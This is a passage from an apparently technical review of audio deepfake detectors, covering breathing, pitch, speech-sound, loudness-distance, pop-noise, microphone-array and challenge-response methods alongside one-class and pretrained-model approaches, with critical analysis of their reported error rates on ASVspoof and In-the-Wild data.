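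Their detector first finds the breaths in a recording. A breath is louder than silence but quieter than speech, and most of its energy is at lower frequencies. The team marked every breath in about five hours of podcasts by four speakers, then trained a small network to decide, for each twentieth of a second, whether the speaker was breathing. The detector then calculates the number of breaths per minute, their average length and the average gap between them over the whole recording.

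The test used audio versions of news articles from four outlets, two with human readers and two with synthetic voices. Layton and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one outlet of each kind and tested it on the other two. It classified all 232 test articles correctly, 205 of them fake and 27 genuine, which gives an EER of 0%.

The fakes came from an outlet that was not in the training data, but nobody outside the outlets knows which generators they used, and both may have used the same one. The test included only one outlet for real speech and one for fakes, so any consistent difference in how the two edit their audio would also have helped the classifier. Its EER on its own training articles was 14%, so the test articles were evidently easier to tell apart.

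Layton and colleagues also tried a rule that flags a recording if any of the three breath measurements is zero. They report an accuracy of 90%, although their counts for this rule add up to 200 fakes and 32 genuine articles instead of 205 and 27. This is one of the few published tests of a pure constraint, a rule that isn't fitted to any generator's output.

A comparison detector based on wav2vec 2.0, which had done very well on ASVspoof 2021, flagged 24 of the 27 human readers as fake. After further training on the first two outlets, it classified those perfectly but accepted all 205 fakes from the third as real. In this one small comparison, the breath measurements carried over to new outlets, unlike the learned features.

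A missing breath is weak evidence in a short clip. Speakers take 8 to 14 breaths a minute, so a five-second recording contains about one, and 93% of the ASVspoof 2021 recordings are shorter than five seconds. Genuine recordings can also lack audible breaths, because an editor has cut them or the microphone was too far away. The team chose podcasts in which the breathing was noticeable.

The larger problem is that speech generators can now produce breath sounds. CosyVoice2, an open text-to-speech system used as the baseline in *NonverbalTTS* (2025), already produces breaths, laughter and coughs. *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* (2026) describes a synthesizer with a separate symbol for each of 16 nonverbal sounds, so users can control when they occur. Voice conversion can pass a breath check even more easily, since it seems to keep the source speaker's breathing pattern. Layton and colleagues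 expect their detector to do worse once fakes often include breaths, and suggest checking whether the breaths come at sensible points in the sentence. *BreathNet* (2026) instead uses breaths to guide the training of a self-supervised model.

### Pitch and irregularities in the voice

Prosody is the melody, rhythm and stress of speech. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector on six measurements that speech therapists and linguists use to describe voices. Two of these are the average and the spread of the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. This rate is typically about 125 vibrations a second for men and 210 for women.

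Another is jitter, the small variation in length from one vibration to the next. If T is the length of a vibration,

jitter = 100 × (average difference between neighboring T) / (average T)

Suppose four vibrations last 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds. The differences between neighbouring vibrations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.133. Dividing that by the average length of a vibration gives a jitter of about 1.7%. A perfectly regular buzz has a jitter of zero. Shimmer is the same calculation for the strength of each vibration. The last two measurements are the average and spread of the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the repeating part of the sound with the noisy part. A voice with 100 times as much energy in the repeating part has a ratio of 20 decibels.

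Warren and colleagues trained a neural network on these measurements and tested it on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task. They report an accuracy of 93%, but about 96% of the test recordings were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored higher. The EER of 24.7% is more informative. It is similar to those of the challenge's four baselines (22.4% to 25.6%) and far worse than the 2.85% that detectors based on self-supervised models later reached.

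The network's EER was 4.0% on its training data, 10.5% on new recordings of the same attacks and 24.7% on the evaluation set, which tested it on unseen attacks. Some of that last increase probably comes from unfamiliar genuine speech, which had also caused errors in other detectors on the same task. Even so, measuring the voice instead of the spectrum didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy.

Known fakes influenced what the detector measured, as they did the vocal-tract thresholds. Standard pitch-tracking software is designed for human speakers and ignores sounds no human would make. Warren and colleagues therefore searched for better settings by training 2,200 networks and keeping the settings with the lowest EER.

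Synthetic voices had more jitter and shimmer than real ones at the moments that most affected the network's decisions, although one might expect less if synthetic voices were too regular. They also had a lower average pitch, but pitch depends heavily on the speaker, so a different mix of men and women in the two classes could explain the difference.

Warren and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. They added faint noise to 2,800 recordings and adjusted it step by step to mislead RawNet2, the best of the four baselines. No sample of the waveform could change by more than 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. RawNet2's accuracy fell to 0.7%, while the prosody detector's accuracy hardly changed on the same files.

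That doesn't show that the prosody detector resists adaptive attacks, because the noise was designed to fool RawNet2 and the team didn't attack their own detector. They argue that this kind of attack can't work on it because its pitch tracker, like the vocal-tract detector, is not differentiable. But an attacker who knows what the detector measures could edit the pitch directly, or generate many versions of a sentence and keep the one whose measurements look most human.

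### Thirty-six markers at once

The broadest test of bodily evidence so far, *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Staněk, Frič and colleagues, 2026), measured 36 markers in each recording. Fourteen describe breathing, including how often the speaker inhales and how breaths line up with speech. Sixteen describe the voice, including several versions of jitter and shimmer. The other six describe timing, including pauses, speaking speed and fillers such as "um".

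They pooled English recordings from several public datasets, keeping only those longer than 14 seconds. That left 12,198 genuine recordings and 70,085 fakes. They trained two simple classifiers on the markers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM). Logistic regression gives each marker a fixed weight and adds up the weighted values. An SVM can draw a curved boundary between genuine and fake recordings, so it can use combinations of markers.

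| Training and test data | Logistic regression EER | SVM EER |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets in both | 27.60% | 21.40% |
| One pair of datasets removed from both | 29.47% | 41.25% |
| Trained without that pair, tested on it | 32.77% | 37.83% |

The best result, an EER of 21.40%, looks fragile. The SVM's EER nearly doubled without the excluded pair, MLAAD and M-AILABS, which makes up only about 2% of the recordings. Logistic regression's EER rose by only 3.3 percentage points on the excluded pair. It lost less accuracy than many artifact detectors do, but it still misjudged about a third of the recordings.

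Staněk and colleagues warn that the classifiers may have learned differences between datasets instead of differences between people and machines. One dataset in the pool, SpeechFake, supplied about two-thirds of the fakes but only 16% of the genuine speech, and two smaller datasets contained only fakes. A detector that ignored the voice and flagged every recording from these three datasets would catch 69% of the fakes and wrongly reject 16% of the genuine recordings, which is about as good as the published results. The classifiers may not have done this, but their error rates can't rule it out.

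The third row of the table isn't a reliable test on unseen attacks either. Some datasets don't record which generator or speaker produced each file, so the same generators or speakers may appear in both the training and test data.

The logistic regression weights are also hard to explain by physiology. Higher values on one measure of shimmer pushed the score strongly toward "genuine," while higher values on another measure of nearly the same thing pushed it almost as strongly toward "fake," so the two partly cancel out. Longer breaths counted as evidence of a fake, and more frequent breaths as weak evidence of a real speaker. But at normal breathing rates, a 14-second recording contains only two or three breaths, too few for a reliable average. Staněk and colleagues describe the work as an initial step and don't propose it as a replacement for neural detectors.

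### Individual speech sounds

Other researchers look for the sounds that generators get wrong. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) cites an evaluation of 23 modern generators that reproduced pitch contours very well. The generators did worse on nasals such as "m" and on consonants that block or constrict the airflow, such as "t". If so, checking for unnatural melody is a poor way to detect these generators.

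Some sounds are harder to generate than others for physical reasons. A vowel repeats the same pattern many times, which suits the way most vocoders work. A "t" is a single brief burst that a vocoder can smear. An "s" is turbulent noise spread over many frequencies. In an "m", the nose and closed mouth form connected cavities that cancel some frequencies.

Chhibber and colleagues built a detector that shows how much each type of sound contributed to its decision:

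P(fake) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_M P_M

P₁ is the probability that the recording is fake, judging by the first type of sound, and w₁ is the weight of that type in the utterance. The weights add to 1. If vowels have a weight of 0.6 and a probability of 0.3, and consonants have a weight of 0.4 and a probability of 0.9, the total score is 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54, and consonants account for two-thirds of it.

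The detector was trained and tested on three collections, including ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, whose test sets both contain attacks absent from their training data. In all three, the most useful sounds were bursts, hisses, nasals and the brief closures around silence. The detector learns from labeled fakes, so these rankings reflect the weaknesses of the generators in its training data and could change with the next generation of synthesizers.

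Chhibber and colleagues also mention the width of the vocal tract's resonances, which would suit a range check based only on genuine speech. The tract loses energy through soft tissue, friction and the opening at the lips, so its lower resonances are usually 40 to 200 hertz wide. Generators often produce implausibly narrow ones.

*Phoneme-Level Feature Discrepancies* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2024) reports a more detailed test on unseen attacks. Its detector averages WavLM features over each speech sound, then examines how neighboring sounds follow one another. The team trained it on some of the synthesizers in the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data and held back others.

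| Fakes in the test | EER |
|---|---|
| Synthesizers in the training data | 4.27% |
| Unseen, traditional vocoder | 3.00% |
| Unseen, joined pieces of recorded speech | 4.55% |
| Unseen, neural vocoder that generates all samples together | 5.76% |
| Unseen, neural vocoder that generates samples in sequence | 9.59% |
| Unseen, type unknown | 9.81% |

These are the best results on unseen attacks of any method in this section. But WavLM had already been trained on a lot of genuine speech, which gave Zhang and colleagues' detector an advantage over most of those they compared it with. When they trained the detector on a different collection and tested it on In-the-Wild, its EER was 16.07%. Without the averaging and two other components that depend on it, the EER was 32.84%, so dividing the recording into speech sounds seems to help.

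It is less clear that the detector uses information about how people make those sounds. The software that identifies them has an error rate of about 40%, so averaging over short, fairly uniform stretches of sound may matter more than identifying each sound. The detector learned its cues from fakes and doesn't test a physical property chosen in advance.

### Loudness and distance

A recording also contains evidence of where the speaker stood. Sound from a small source spreads out over a sphere, so its intensity I at distance d is

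I = P / (4πd²)

where P is the power of the source. When the distance doubles, the intensity falls to a quarter, or by about 6 decibels. In a real video, a voice should therefore get louder as the speaker approaches. Someone who adds synthetic speech to the video may forget to match the two.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency*, tested for this mismatch. Many cameras adjust their recording volume automatically, which hides changes in loudness, so the team used two ratios that these adjustments affect less. These are the ratio of speech to background noise and the ratio of sound arriving in the first 50 milliseconds to later echoes. Both should fall by about 6 decibels when the distance doubles, because the direct sound weakens while the noise and late echoes stay roughly the same. Software estimates the speaker's relative distance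 from the image of the face. The detector then groups moments with similar distances and measures how much the two ratios vary within each group.

The results are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The other two detectors in the table check whether lip movements match the speech.

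| Test videos | Distance and loudness | SpeechForensics | AuViRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 videos with noticeable speaker movement | 0.745 | 0.510 | 0.552 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, same source as the training data | 0.733 | 0.696 | 0.689 |
| RealWorld, a different dataset with mostly still speakers | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.643 |

The distance check did best when speakers moved, as the physics suggests it should, but its AUC of 0.745 came from only 40 videos and could easily be off by 0.15 either way. It did much worse on the other dataset, perhaps because there is little to compare when a speaker stays still. Both datasets contain fakes collected online, and the evaluation didn't hold out particular generators. Averaging the distance check's scores with those of SpeechForensics raised the AUC to 0.779 on Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 0.797 on RealWorld, so the two kinds of evidence partly complement each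 other.

The detector only loosely tests the law it is based on. The law predicts that the ratios will change with distance, but the detector measures how much they vary at roughly the same distance. A fake voice that stayed equally loud as the speaker walked away would violate the law, yet its ratios might vary little at any one distance. Kim and colleagues also expect fakes to have less varied acoustics because synthetic speech is smoother, a difference unrelated to distance. Some of the detector's success may therefore come from ordinary generation artifacts.

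Genuine videos can break the rule too. A clip-on microphone stays at the same distance from the mouth however far the speaker walks from the camera. The check can be run on a finished video alone, but a newsroom would have to know where the microphone was to interpret the result.

### Breath that reaches the microphone

Defenders who own the microphone can look for pop noise, which few finished recordings contain. Pop noise is the low thump made when somebody says "p" close to a microphone and the puff of air strikes it. A loudspeaker vibrates the air without blowing it forward in the same way. Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015), in *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, proposed using pop noise to check for a live speaker.

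Tests for a live speaker change what counts as an unseen attack. If attackers can't bypass the microphone, they have to play any synthetic voice through a loudspeaker. The detector can then ignore which synthesizer made the voice, so a new synthesizer should pose no new problem. However, the detector may still fail on an unfamiliar loudspeaker, microphone or distance.

The VoicePop detector looks for pops, which are short bursts of low-frequency energy. It summarizes the spectrum of each pop, then uses a classifier trained on genuine and fake examples. Replaying a recording makes the pops weaker and less consistent but doesn't remove them. In *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) tested a re-creation of VoicePop on ASVspoof 2019. Its accuracy was 69.29%, but it fell to 37.52% when they used equal numbers of real and fake recordings, where guessing would give 50%.

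These figures are weak evidence of how well pop noise works for its intended task. The recordings came from the logical access data, so none of the fakes had passed through a loudspeaker, and the genuine speech was recorded in a studio, where engineers usually try to prevent pops. The result does show that a test designed for a controlled microphone can be useless on an arbitrary file. A pop could come from the original recording or have been added by an editor, and the absence of pops may mean only that the speaker stood back from the microphone.

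Ordinary built-in microphones can in principle pick up pop noise, according to the project page for *POCO*, a public collection of pop-noise recordings. For *POCO*, Akimoto, Liew and colleagues (2020) recorded speech with and without pop noise at several distances and positions so that others could study how close the speaker must be in practice.

### Microphone arrays

A smart speaker picks up speech from across the room, too far away for a puff of air to reach it, but it usually has several microphones in a ring. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents ArrayID, a detector that uses differences between the microphones' signals to distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker.

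At each frequency, ArrayID measures how much the sound's strength varies from one microphone to the next. The team calls the resulting pattern the array fingerprint. In their simplified model, the sound fades at a rate α as it travels, so

fingerprint = α × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the distances from the speaker to the microphones. With six microphones in a ring, σ hardly changes as the person moves around the room. With two, it can range from zero to about 7 cm, because both may be equally far from the speaker or one may be directly behind the other. The ring therefore makes the fingerprint stable.

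The model treats a mouth and a loudspeaker each as a single point, and two points making the same sound in the same place would produce the same pattern. It therefore doesn't explain why their fingerprints differ. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that real mouths and loudspeakers are not points. The evidence comes from how their size and shape spread the sound, which the equation leaves out. A small neural network learns this difference from recordings of people and of replays. It also receives two other sets of features describing the spectrum, so the results don't depend on the fingerprint alone.

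The team recorded 20 people and replayed their voices through 14 devices, which gave 10,241 genuine samples and 22,539 replays.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same people and devices in training and test | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| People absent from the training data, average | 92.97% |
| People absent from the training data, worst case | 74.53% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |

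ArrayID's published accuracy of 99.84% comes from training on half the samples and testing on the other half, so every person and loudspeaker in the test also appeared in the training data. When Meng and colleagues left one person at a time out of training, the error rate rose from 0.16% to about 7%. For the worst-affected person, the detector did little better than flagging every sample as a replay, which would have been right about 69% of the time across the whole dataset. When new users first recorded some genuine speech, ArrayID again caught more than 99% of the replays, without training on any replays of those users.

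Testing on new loudspeakers is more important, since the attacker chooses the loudspeaker, but the team didn't run a test that deliberately left some loudspeakers out of training. In the experiment with new users' genuine speech, they dropped two of the 20 people because nobody else's recordings involved the same devices. The 99% figure therefore applies only to loudspeakers that were included in training.

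Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on modulated attacks, which it hadn't trained on. Every loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and a detector with one microphone can learn to recognize this. In a modulated attack, the attacker measures the loudspeaker's effect and alters the recording to cancel it, so that the replay has nearly the same spectrum as live speech at one microphone. ArrayID caught 100%, 97.29% and 92.74% of these replays from three devices. But the attack's inventors had designed it to beat detectors with one microphone, and Meng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tried to imitate the pattern across all six microphones.

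### Challenge and response

A defender who can interact with the speaker can also choose the test at the last moment. In a challenge-response check, the defender asks for something unpredictable and examines the answer. The simplest version is to have the caller read a random phrase. This defeats even a perfect digital copy of an old recording, unless the attacker already has a recording of that phrase. An attacker with recordings of 50 phrases from a list of 1,000 has a 5% chance of having the right one. If the caller must read two different phrases, the chance of having both falls to about 0.25%.

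Asking a caller to repeat a random phrase doesn't stop an attacker who can generate speech during the call. Text-to-speech can read any phrase, and voice conversion lets the attacker say it in the target's voice. The challenge has to be something the attacker's tool does badly. Sun and colleagues note that text-to-speech systems tend to be consistent on common words but can produce irregular accents on rare ones. A system could ask for unusual names, a whisper or a sentence spoken while laughing. A tool trained mostly on ordinary speech may handle these badly, though developers can train it on them once they become common challenges.

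Challenges can also make the physical tests more informative. A missing pop is weak evidence of a fake in a random clip, but it is suspicious if the system has just asked the caller to hold the phone close and say "Peter Piper." The system could also ask the caller to move the phone from 60 cm away to 15 cm, which should raise the direct sound by about 12 decibels if the phone doesn't adjust the volume automatically. An attacker playing fake speech through a loudspeaker can move the phone too, so this test would mainly catch someone who feeds a digital signal straight into the line without adjusting its level.

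These challenges burden genuine callers, some of whom can't whisper, read a prompt or hear the instructions clearly. The defender also has to decide how strange an answer must be before rejecting it, which is hard because people perform unfamiliar tasks in very different ways. None of the detectors described above has a published error rate with a challenge chosen at the time of use, so it is unknown how well this would work against unseen generators.

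## Detectors that learn from genuine speech, and a comparison of all the kinds

The vocal-tract and breath detectors measure properties that their designers chose in advance. Designers can also train a network on a large amount of genuine speech to find what the recordings have in common. Genuine speech should change less than fakes do, because people's bodies will stay the same as new synthesizers replace today's. But the training speech has to be varied enough to represent future speakers and microphones. The leading systems of 2021 were not trained on enough variety, and they scored genuine speech from an unfamiliar collection as low as fakes.

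Nearly all detectors of this kind also train on labeled fakes at some stage, so they mix the two approaches.

### One-class training

The usual two-class loss pulls genuine recordings toward one direction in the network's internal space and fakes toward the opposite one. Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020), in *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, argue that this overfits to known fakes, because it gathers them into a tight group that future fakes may fall outside. Their loss, OC-Softmax, gathers only the genuine speech into a tight group.

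The network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that defines a direction. Let s be the cosine of the angle between that direction and a learned reference direction for genuine speech. It is 1 when the two coincide, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. With the published settings, the loss is

genuine recording: log(1 + e^(20 × (0.9 − s)))

fake recording: log(1 + e^(20 × (s − 0.2)))

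| s | Loss if genuine | Loss if fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 18.0 | 0.02 |
| −0.9 | 36.0 | 0.00 |

The loss is low for a genuine recording only within about 26 degrees of the reference direction, and for a fake almost anywhere beyond about 78 degrees, so training does little to group the fakes together. At test time, s is the detector's score.

The name "one-class" is a little misleading, because the training set had 22,800 fakes as well as 2,580 genuine recordings, and the fakes influence which features the network learns.

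Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on ASVspoof 2019 with both losses. Switching from the ordinary loss to OC-Softmax lowered the EER from 0.35% to 0.20% on known attacks and from 4.69% to 2.19% on the evaluation set, where most attacks are new. Nearly all of the improvement on the evaluation set came from three of its 13 attacks, chiefly A17, on which the EER fell from 23.48% to 9.22%. OC-Softmax did slightly better on five of the other ten and slightly worse on the rest.

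This test suits the method, because the genuine speech in training and evaluation came from the same studio collection. *SAMO* (2022) also raises the concern that genuine speech may form several dense regions, and that squeezing them into one cluster could let unseen fakes fall in the gaps between them.

The advantage is also less clear with a pretrained front end. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) compared OC-Softmax with a loss that pulls genuine speech toward one center and fakes toward another, combining each with the usual classification loss. The average EER over 12 test sets was 9.15% with OC-Softmax and 7.61% with the two-center loss. A single test set produced three-quarters of that gap, so the two losses probably perform similarly, but the result doesn't support the idea that grouping the fakes hurts detection.

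### SLIM and the match between voice and words

*SLIM*, short for style-linguistics mismatch (Zhu, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024), starts from a more specific idea of what genuine recordings have in common, which is that how people speak and what they say depend on each other. Emotion, for example, affects both the voice and the choice of words. Most synthesizers represent speaking style and linguistic content separately and then combine them, so the two may match less well than in genuine speech.

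In a preliminary check, Zhu and colleagues used 100 genuine recordings to find which aspects of style and content correlate most strongly. On speakers outside that sample, the correlation was 0.31 for genuine speech and between 0.20 and 0.25 for speech from six generators.

The full detector trains in two stages, the first of which uses only genuine speech. The recordings come from Common Voice, a collection made online by many speakers, and RAVDESS, a collection of emotional speech. One pretrained network describes the style of each moment and another describes its linguistic content. Small added networks compress these descriptions into two lists of 256 numbers, S and L, and learn to minimize

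average of ‖S − L‖² over the recording + λ × (redundancy within S + redundancy within L)

The first term makes S and L match. The networks could make them match perfectly by outputting zero for everything, but the redundancy terms penalize that because they push the 256 numbers to carry different information. The weight λ sets how much the redundancy terms count.

In the second stage, a classifier learns from the labeled ASVspoof 2019 recordings. It receives two inputs: the original descriptions, and S and L, here called the matched features. The table gives EERs for each input alone and for both together. MLAAD contains output from recent open-source synthesizers.

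| Input to the classifier | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild | MLAAD, English part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 3.5% | 9.0% | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Matched features | 2.8% | 20.5% | 25.8% | 19.8% |
| Both (SLIM) | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.9% | 13.5% |

On the In-the-Wild dataset, the matched features were no better than the original descriptions, but using both halved the error. The two seem to catch different fakes. For example, the matched features exposed a fake with unnaturally long pauses around a phrase, and the original descriptions exposed one with audible high-frequency artifacts.

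The distance between S and L could be used to detect fakes without training on any. Zhu and colleagues found that this distance was larger on average for fakes in all three collections they checked, but the ranges for real and fake speech overlapped heavily. They give no error rate for using the distance this way. They also warn that SLIM may flag real people whose speech is unusual, such as those with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles.

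*Learn from Real* (Zhu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports an EER of 5.5% for a version of SLIM entered in ASVspoof 5, which made it the best open-condition entry identified as a single detector. In development, adding the matched features to a WavLM detector cut the EER on a preliminary part of the evaluation set from 13.4% to 7.1%, but raised it on In-the-Wild from 20.0% to 25.7%. The team then added copies of the training recordings distorted with RawBoost, a tool that simulates several kinds of noise, and the In-the-Wild EER fell to 10.8%. They don't report results for WavLM with RawBoost but without SLIM, so it is unclear how much SLIM contributed to the final result.

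### Pretraining on genuine speech

Self-supervised models learn from far more genuine speech than either of these methods. Developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the network to use the surrounding sound to identify what is missing. Wav2vec 2.0 picks the right answer from a set that includes decoys, and HuBERT predicts which of a fixed set of sound categories fits. WavLM also learns to handle noise. This training requires no labels, and a network that does well at it must have learned a great deal about how speech normally unfolds.

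Detector developers then add a classifier and usually fine-tune the whole network on labeled fakes. In Zhu and colleagues' SLIM experiments, full fine-tuning meant adjusting about 317 million weights instead of roughly 10 million in the added parts. The fine-tuned detector therefore combines knowledge of genuine speech with whatever it learned from the fakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning helps with unfamiliar data. In the SLIM experiments, which used ASVspoof 2019 for training, fine-tuning lowered the In-the-Wild EER of a wav2vec 2.0 detector from 30.2% to 18.6%. In *Learn from Real*, which used ASVspoof 5, fine-tuning raised the In-the-Wild EER of all three models tested, for example from 20.0% to 29.6% for WavLM. The team cautions that they had little time to tune the settings.

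Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, tested how much the choice of pretrained model matters. They fine-tuned four models of similar size, with the same classifier, on the ASVspoof 5 training set and MLAAD. XLSR is a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0.

| Pretrained model | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake, pauses removed | ASVspoof 5 | Average of five tests |
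|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 29.39% | 9.36% | 18.18% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 15.52% | 7.41% | 10.62% |
| WavLM | 10.26% | 10.12% | 8.67% |
| XLSR | 5.97% | 12.37% | 5.75% |

Network size can't explain these differences. Dao and colleagues attribute XLSR's lead to its pretraining on 436,000 hours of varied speech in many languages. The averages slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the team used one of the five tests, In-the-Wild, to choose the final version of each detector.

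XLSR came last on ASVspoof 5. Dao and colleagues suspect that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had an advantage because they had learned from Libri-Light, an audiobook collection also used to create several of the attacks. But according to *Learn from Real*, XLSR also broke the challenge's data rules.

The labeled data are a better explanation. When Dao and colleagues left MLAAD out of training, XLSR's EER on ASVspoof 5 was only 4.73%. Adding MLAAD raised the error only on recordings that had passed through codecs. On the rest, the EER fell from 0.95% to 0.53%. Although XLSR had learned a lot about genuine speech, the detector still picked up a misleading difference between two training sets.

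Network size seems to matter less than the pretraining data. Lopez and colleagues compared versions of XLS-R, the same family of multilingual models, with 300 million and one billion weights. The larger version had a lower average EER over ten tests (3.60% compared with 4.26%), but the whole gain came from In-the-Wild. On the other nine tests, its average EER was slightly higher than the smaller version's.

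Knowledge gained in pretraining also has limits. In *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*, Das, El Kheir and colleagues (2026) found that no single pretrained model worked well across speech, singing, music and environmental sounds.

### What produced the open-condition gain in ASVspoof 5

In ASVspoof 5, entries in the open condition made far fewer errors than those in the closed condition. Some teams entered both conditions, which allows a closer comparison. The table uses the results that Wang and colleagues published in 2024.

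| Team | EER, closed | EER, open | Pretrained model in open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 14.33% | 2.59% | Yes |
| T27 | 26.17% | 3.42% | Yes |
| T23 | 20.13% | 4.16% | Yes |
| T06 | 28.41% | 5.02% | Yes |
| T47 | 9.18% | 9.18% | No |

Nine identified teams added a pretrained model in the open condition, and all nine cut their EER by more than half. Two teams entered both conditions without one, and their EERs did not change. The pretrained models clearly helped, but several other things also changed when teams added them.

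One is labeled data. According to *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024), the winning team, T45, also trained its open entry on ASVspoof 2021 and on data from its own business. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) describes adding about 500 hours of synthetic speech. Extra fakes weren't essential, though. SLIM's classifier learned only from the challenge's labeled recordings, yet its EER was 5.5%, well below the 8.61% of the best closed entry, which combined several detectors.

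The attacks may also have favored the open condition. Their creators tuned the development and evaluation attacks against three detectors, AASIST, RawNet2 and a small convolutional network, none of which used a pretrained model. Many closed entries used the same designs, so they faced attacks tuned to fool similar detectors. The closed ranking fits this explanation. The two best entries used other architectures and had EERs of 8.61% and 9.18%, while the fourth and fifth used AASIST, one of them with RawNet2, and had EERs above 14%. But five entries that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm the explanation.

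Overlap in the genuine speech is hard to rule out. The organizers removed evaluation speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, a collection permitted for pretrained models, and barred models pretrained on Libri-Light because it shares speakers with the evaluation set. But LibriSpeech and the challenge's own recordings come from the same audiobook source, so a model pretrained on LibriSpeech has still been trained on similar recordings, though by different speakers. That could help explain why the top open systems did so much worse on speech from other sources.

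The clearest evidence for pretraining itself is the plain WavLM detector in *Learn from Real*. It followed the overlap rules, kept the pretrained network frozen, and used no extra fakes or augmentation. Its EER was 13.4% on the preliminary set, while the AASIST baseline had 29.12% on the full evaluation set. Pretraining may have halved the error, although WavLM is a much larger network than AASIST and the tuned attacks put AASIST at a disadvantage. Augmentation can bring a similar gain. Lopez and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on ASVspoof 5 data alone and reduced its EER from 7.68% to 3.57% by adding noise, echoes and RawBoost. To isolate the effect of knowing genuine speech, someone would have to train the same large network with and without pretraining, on the same labeled recordings.

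Lopez and colleagues found further evidence that detectors often fail on genuine speech. One of their detectors, trained on other data, had an EER of 19.26% on the ASVspoof 5 test set even though it recognized nearly all the fakes. The errors came from genuine recordings that had gone through codecs.

### Hybrids

*BreathNet* combines a pretrained model with a bodily cue, breathing, and a form of one-class training. Separate software marks the frames that contain a breath. During training, the network multiplies its features in each frame by a learned factor between 1 and 2 that depends on whether the frame is marked, which should make the pretrained model more sensitive to breaths. Parts of the loss pull genuine recordings toward a common center and push away both fakes and averages of pairs of fakes, which stand in for attacks that don't exist yet.

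The team trained the detector on ASVspoof 2019, and it had an EER of 4.70% on In-the-Wild. The table shows the results on In-the-Wild when the team removed one part at a time.

| Version | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.70% |
| Without the breath module | 6.16% |
| Without the separate frequency features | 6.01% |
| Without pulling or pushing | 6.20% |
| With pulling but without pushing | 8.13% |

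The breath module helped about as much as the frequency features did. Its average benefit across the four test sets is smaller than reported. The published average without the module is 3.43%, but the four results average 2.43%, compared with 1.99% for the complete version. The recordings are also cut to about four seconds, which is too short for many of them to contain a breath.

This detector performed worse when it pulled genuine speech together without pushing fakes away than when it did neither. A compact representation of genuine speech helped it only when labeled fakes were also used to set the boundary.

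### All the kinds in one table

The table compares each detector's EER on familiar and unfamiliar data. The difference is in percentage points, and the ratio is the unfamiliar EER divided by the familiar one. T27 and T43 are two of the leading open-condition systems from ASVspoof 5.

| Detector | Source | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact: RawNet2 | Zhu and colleagues | 3.0%, ASVspoof 2019 | 37.8%, In-the-Wild | +34.8 | 12.6 |
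| Pretrained, fine-tuned: wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | Zhu and colleagues | 0.2%, ASVspoof 2019 | 17.5%, In-the-Wild | +17.3 | 88 |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned: T27 | Wang and colleagues | 3.30%, ASVspoof 5 | 13.37%, In-the-Wild | +10.1 | 4.1 |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned: T43 | Wang and colleagues | 4.33%, ASVspoof 5 | 6.85%, In-the-Wild | +2.5 | 1.6 |
| One-class: OC-Softmax | Zhang and colleagues | 0.20%, ASVspoof 2019, known attacks | 2.19%, ASVspoof 2019, mostly new attacks | +2.0 | 11 |
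| Style and content: SLIM, original version | Zhu and colleagues | 0.6%, ASVspoof 2019 | 12.9%, In-the-Wild | +12.3 | 21.5 |
| Style and content: SLIM, challenge version | Zhu and colleagues | 5.5%, ASVspoof 5 | 10.8%, In-the-Wild | +5.3 | 2.0 |
| Hybrid: BreathNet | *BreathNet* | 0.23%, ASVspoof 2019 | 4.70%, In-the-Wild | +4.5 | 20 |
| Bodily measurements: pitch and voice irregularities | Warren and colleagues | 10.5%, known attacks | 24.7%, ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | +14.2 | 2.4 |
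| Bodily measurements: 36 markers, logistic regression | Staněk and colleagues | 29.47%, pooled datasets | 32.77%, MLAAD and M-AILABS | +3.3 | 1.1 |
| Bodily measurements: 36 markers, SVM | Staněk and colleagues | 41.25%, pooled datasets | 37.83%, MLAAD and M-AILABS | −3.4 | 0.9 |
| Bodily measurements: breathing statistics | Layton and colleagues | 14%, two news outlets | 0%, two other outlets | −14 | 0 |

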